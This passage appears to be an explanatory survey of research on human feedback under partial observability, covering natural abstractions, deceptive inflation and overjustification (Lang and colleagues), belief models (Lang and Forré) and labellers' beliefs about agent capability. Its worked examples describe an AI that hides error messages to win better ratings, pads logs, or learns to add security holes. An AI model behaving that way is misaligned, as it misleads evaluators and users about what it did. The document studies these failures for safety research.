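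There has been little testing. The examples in Wentworth and Lorell's paper are gases, coins, dice and simple random processes, none of which people value for its own sake. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, says the literature has too few worked examples and is vague about how the mathematics applies to them. According to *The Plan*, a 2025 progress report, natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, but the programme's main focus shifted that year. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the field, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten people working full time.

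### Caring only about what we can grasp

Q Home argues in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025) that people care only about variables they could in principle easily understand or control, since nobody could have come to value anything else. People care about diamonds and how they look, less about the individual atoms in them, and least of all about the quantum entanglement between those atoms and other things. We could therefore rank variables by how easy they are to grasp, build a series of models that starts with the simplest variables and adds harder ones, and look for what people value in the simpler models. This proposal doesn't require other minds to share our concepts.

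The essay compares this to a way of cheating at video games. A player who wants unlimited lives scans the computer's memory, loses a life, and discards every variable that didn't go down. He then gains a life and discards those that didn't go up. After a few rounds, only a few variables are left. Often there are two, one that controls the number of lives and one that controls the number on the screen. The method can therefore end with the pair that Wentworth wants to tell apart, the real quantity and its appearance. The player can separate them by changing one and seeing whether he survives, but nobody has an equally simple test for a friend's happiness.

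Q Home hasn't formalised the principle, and readers disputed it. One objected that we value friends partly because we never fully understand them. Q Home replied that we can care about the understandable properties of something we don't understand, and that the aim is only to build an AI that does limited tasks without disturbing what people value. Charlie Steiner objected that a variable's simplicity depends on the language that describes it, as with Bigfoot and the universal prior, so something simple for the AI may be complicated for us. What is easy to control also depends on the technology available. An AI asked to make cars pink is supposed to find using paint easier than tampering with people's eyesight. Steiner pointed out that paint is easy to use only because factories already make it, and that an AI starting from nothing might learn to manipulate people first.

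## Feedback from people who misjudge what an AI did, 2024 to 2026

People who train AI systems often can't see what the system they are judging has done. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* recounts that the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball but seemed on video to be holding it. People wanted a grasp and approved these attempts because they believed they had seen one.

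### What a rating measures

The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show a person two responses, or two records of what an AI did, and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a response. They then train the AI to produce whatever the reward model scores highest. The usual formula is the one that gave us the film viewer's tastes from how often she chose each kind of film. If two options are worth *G*₁ and *G*₂ to a person, she picks the first with probability

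1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*G*₁ − *G*₂))),

where exp(*x*) is *e* raised to the power *x* and β measures how reliable she is.

If a reviewer sees everything that happened, and the formula for how she chooses is correct, enough of her comparisons reveal what every course of events is worth to her, up to an additive constant. Otherwise, if she misses something, they reveal only what she thinks the options are worth. For example, a reviewer who approves a program with a security hole may have missed the hole, or may have seen it and not minded, but standard RLHF assumes that she saw it.

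### Training an AI to look good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this assumption leads to. In their model, the AI sees everything, but the evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file. She gives each possible course of events *s* a probability *B*(*s* | *o*) and rates the log at

Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*),

which is the average value of what might have happened. (This is how Jeffrey values a piece of news.) The developers treat her rating as a verdict on what did happen, so the AI learns to produce logs that look good.

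In their first example, an AI installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −9, and no attempt 0. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at −0.9.

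| What the AI does | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 9 = −1.5 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.55 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.9 |

The AI learns to hide errors, although this is the worst of the three options. It would stop hiding them if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five ninths. Her estimate of 10 per cent may have been accurate when training began, but once the AI hides errors every time, every empty log means a hidden failure.

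Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where an AI makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and gets a better rating than that policy as a result. They count this as deception, whether or not the AI intends it, because it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

Evaluators can also be too suspicious. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the AI can print a long record of its work, which the user dislikes. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 6, or 4 with the long record. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks there is only an even chance that the AI did the work values the log at 3, so the AI learns to print the record. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", meaning that the AI does worse work to correct an underestimate.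 They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that an empty log means success, she values the log at 5.4 and the AI has no reason to print anything. But the AI can also get an empty log by doing nothing. If installations sometimes fail and produce an error message, doing nothing gets a better rating than trying to install.

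Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's observations depend only on what happened, and the best-rated policy is not the best one, then deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must occur. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If one policy has a lower true value than another but a higher apparent value, it must therefore have a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification.

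The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the AI's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, since she could calculate the policy's average results without looking at logs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The theorem concerns an idealised evaluator and unlimited data, but similar failures occur in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* cites a 2024 study in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating their answers and programs.

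### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

If the developers know exactly what the evaluator believes when she sees each log, they can interpret her rating as a judgment of what she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show that her feedback may still not determine her values.

In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI would have hidden an error. Her rating of that log therefore gives only the average of two values, weighted by her beliefs. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely and rates the log at 6, each success could be worth 6 to her, or a success could be worth 0 with errors shown and 12 with errors hidden. Under the second set of values, with the failures valued correctly, hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.5 and showing them is worth −2.5. The AI would again learn to hide errors, this time with a correct account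 of her beliefs.

In general, we can add any function *h* to her values without changing her feedback if

Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *h*(*s*) = 0

for every observation *o*, provided that the new values can still come from adding up rewards for the separate steps. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the "ambiguity". It is more harmful than the bonuses that cancel out in inverse reinforcement learning, because it can change which policy is best even if the world stays the same. In the second example, only *h* = 0 meets both conditions, so her feedback determines her values.

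Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, using two sets of numbers for each. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, but in one of these the theory still allowed several answers, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If there is ambiguity, some values that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

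### Belief models

A real evaluator doesn't give a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré suppose that she thinks about a few general features, such as whether a program works and whether it is safe. Their belief model has four parts:

- a set of features that she cares about
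- an "ontology", which gives the true strength of each feature in everything the AI might do
- a "feature belief function", which gives the strength she thinks each feature has when she sees a particular observation
- a set of values she might have, where each gives every feature a positive or negative weight

The true value of what the AI did is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by her weight for it. Her rating is the same sum calculated with the strengths she believes are correct. The task is to recover the true value from her rating.

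In a simplified version of one of their examples, a reviewer gives a weight of 4 to a program that works, 1 to simplicity and −10 to a security hole. The developers know what she notices in each program but not her weights.

| Program | What it is like | What she thinks it is like | Her rating | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a security hole | Works | 4 | −6 |
| B | Works, is simple | Works, is simple | 5 | 5 |
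| C | Works, has a security hole | Works, has a security hole | −6 | −6 |

If she rates only A and B, the developers can work out that a working program is worth 4 and simplicity is worth 1. They learn nothing about security holes, because she never thinks she has seen one. A weight of 10 fits her ratings as well as −10 does, and an AI trained with a weight of 10 would add security holes on purpose.

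Program C works but has a security hole, and she rates it −6. Since a working program is worth 4, a hole must have a weight of −10. The developers can then correct her rating of A from 4 to −6. A system that assumed she had noticed everything would have to fit ratings of 4 and −6 to two programs with the same features. Given the value of 4 for a working program, it would average the ratings to −1 and estimate the weight of a hole as −5, half of what it really is to her.

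Lang and Forré call a belief model "complete" if it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. This holds whenever the true features of each thing the AI might do are a weighted sum of the features the reviewer believes she sees in various observations. She can therefore miss security holes in most programs, as long as she sometimes recognises one and the developers know when she does. But if she can never recognise some type of flaw, the developers can't learn from her ratings how much it matters to her.

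An assumption about values can replace a missing observation. In another of their examples, a child called Alice rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to calculate the weight she gives each feature. Three ratings are enough if we assume that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons. If that assumption is wrong, the calculated weights will be wrong too, and the three ratings won't reveal the error.

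Lang and Forré also point out that some belief models are useless. We can describe any person as caring about a single feature called "goodness" and believing that the amount of goodness in each observation equals her rating of it. This model always fits, but the developers would have to know what is good before they could specify it. A useful model must be easier to work out than the person's values.

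The developers might hope to also learn the nurse's beliefs from her ratings, which contain more information than a ranking. Suppose she rates staying at 1, going and loving the job at 2.25, and the news that one or the other will happen at 1.5. Since 1.5 is two fifths of the way from 1 to 2.25, she must think staying is one and a half times as likely as loving the job. Her ratings would then identify her prior, which her ranking could not do.

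The calculation works only if her ratings are proportional to her utilities. If she rates more generously near the top of the scale, her utilities may be 1, 1.714 and 1.333, which belong to the rotated pair and a more hopeful prior. The standard RLHF formula makes a similar assumption about how reliably she picks the better option. Lang and Forré don't use ratings in this way, because they take her beliefs as given. They also assume she has one fixed set of values to recover, so their results support the weak thesis but don't test the strong one.

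### Covering a belief model

Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, so developers can't specify her true belief model. Lang and Forré therefore look for a substitute that "covers" it, meaning that for any values the person might have, the substitute can reproduce both her ratings and the true value to her of everything the AI might do. The substitute can use quite different features from hers. If it is also complete, the developers can infer her values without learning what her features are.

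A more flexible substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. She looks at the grid from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one.

A substitute covers her model if it gives a separate value to pressing in each of the 16 arrangements of hand and button. But it also allows a value of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. She can't tell the two arrangements apart, so these values cancel out in all her ratings. The ambiguity disappears if the developers also assume that turning or reflecting the scene makes no difference to her.

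For more realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad range of data, like those behind chatbots. When such a model reads something, it represents it internally as a long list of numbers. The proposal has three steps:

1. Give a version of the model that understands things as the evaluator does whatever she saw, and record its internal numbers.
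2. Find the weights on those numbers that best predict her ratings.
3. Give a more capable version the full record of what the AI did, and apply the same weights to its numbers to estimate the true value.

The method works only if the person's features can be calculated from the model's internal numbers by multiplying and adding, although nobody has to know the formula. Researchers have found some evidence that this is possible by using "sparse autoencoders", a kind of small neural network, to translate the internal numbers of language models into features that people recognise. But Lang and Forré need an exact translation, which they expect only from a model far more capable than people. If one of the person's features is whether a mathematical proof is correct, the model's numbers must contain that information even when she doesn't know the answer. Demski's doubts about whether good translations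 always exist apply here too.

The first step is the most speculative. If the evaluator's only problem is that she can't see everything, the developers can use the same model for both versions and show it only what she saw while it learns to predict her ratings. This is ordinary RLHF with one change, and it is the easiest part of the proposal to try. If she also misunderstands what she sees, they could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a copy from earlier in its training that might misunderstand the same things.

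Neither of these is sure to work. A model can imitate a person's answers without sharing her misunderstanding internally. In some studies, researchers could tell from a model's internal numbers whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. An earlier copy may be less capable than the final one and still make different mistakes than she does. Lang and Forré report no experiments and describe the proposal as preliminary.

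If it worked, the system would combine the evaluator's values with the AI's account of what happened. Demski criticised this arrangement, but it is easier to defend when the question is whether a program has a security hole, since someone can often check the answer.

Other approaches try to improve the evaluator's information instead of modelling her mistakes. Developers can combine a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones. They can also train an AI to point out flaws, which has helped people find problems in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator question the AI about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to make sure it answers honestly.

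Work in 2026 has continued to treat these problems separately. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) extends the result of Lang and colleagues to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an AI agent did. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also uses the word "belief", but for the system's own beliefs about the world. The system learns a model of how the world works, uses it to calculate probabilities for facts that nobody observes directly, and learns rewards from those probabilities. It can therefore distinguish two situations that look the same but have different histories. Better estimates of this kind won't reveal that a reviewer has misread a log.

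### Beliefs about what an AI can do

An evaluator who sees everything may still be wrong about what the AI will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from the edge. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one who makes mistakes. A person comparing clips of the two routes has to guess how well the car will drive after training.

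Standard RLHF assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip. A later version assumes that they judge each action by what a perfect agent could go on to achieve. Dandekar and colleagues assume that people judge each action by what they expect this particular agent to achieve.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one, after which it either wins 1 or loses 1. A labeller who thinks it will win 90 per cent of the time values the risky action at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and recommends it. If the trained agent wins only 40 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2 and her advice makes the agent perform worse. If she underestimates the agent, her advice makes it too cautious. The agent chooses its later actions itself, but she must treat them as uncertain events because her label affects only the action she was asked about.

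They define the ideal beliefs as those that would lead labellers to produce the best trained agent, given the clips they have to compare. In a simple setting where people compare single actions, they prove a limit on how much performance an agent can lose when a labeller's beliefs differ from the ideal by a given amount. Labellers should assume that the agent will act perfectly if it can learn any behaviour and they can make unlimited comparisons without errors, but this assumption can be harmful when data is limited or the agent is less capable. In experiments with simulated labellers in small grid worlds, beliefs close to the ideal usually gave the best results, and labellers who assumed perfection often did worse.

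Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. They used priming to try to change participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed too, by a statistically significant amount. They conclude that people's preferences depend on what they think the agent can do.

The change in preferences alone can't establish this conclusion. The priming may have changed people's opinion of the agent, as the researchers intended, but it may also have changed how much they cared about avoiding risk, at least for a few minutes. Either way, a reward model trained on such answers would depend partly on how people had been primed, although the priming gave them no reason to change their lasting values.

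Dandekar and colleagues suggest bringing labellers' beliefs closer to what the agent can do, whereas Lang and Forré would leave the beliefs as they are and correct for them. Informing labellers is simpler and needs no model of their minds. But developers would have to tell labellers how capable the agent will be after training, while still collecting the feedback to train it.
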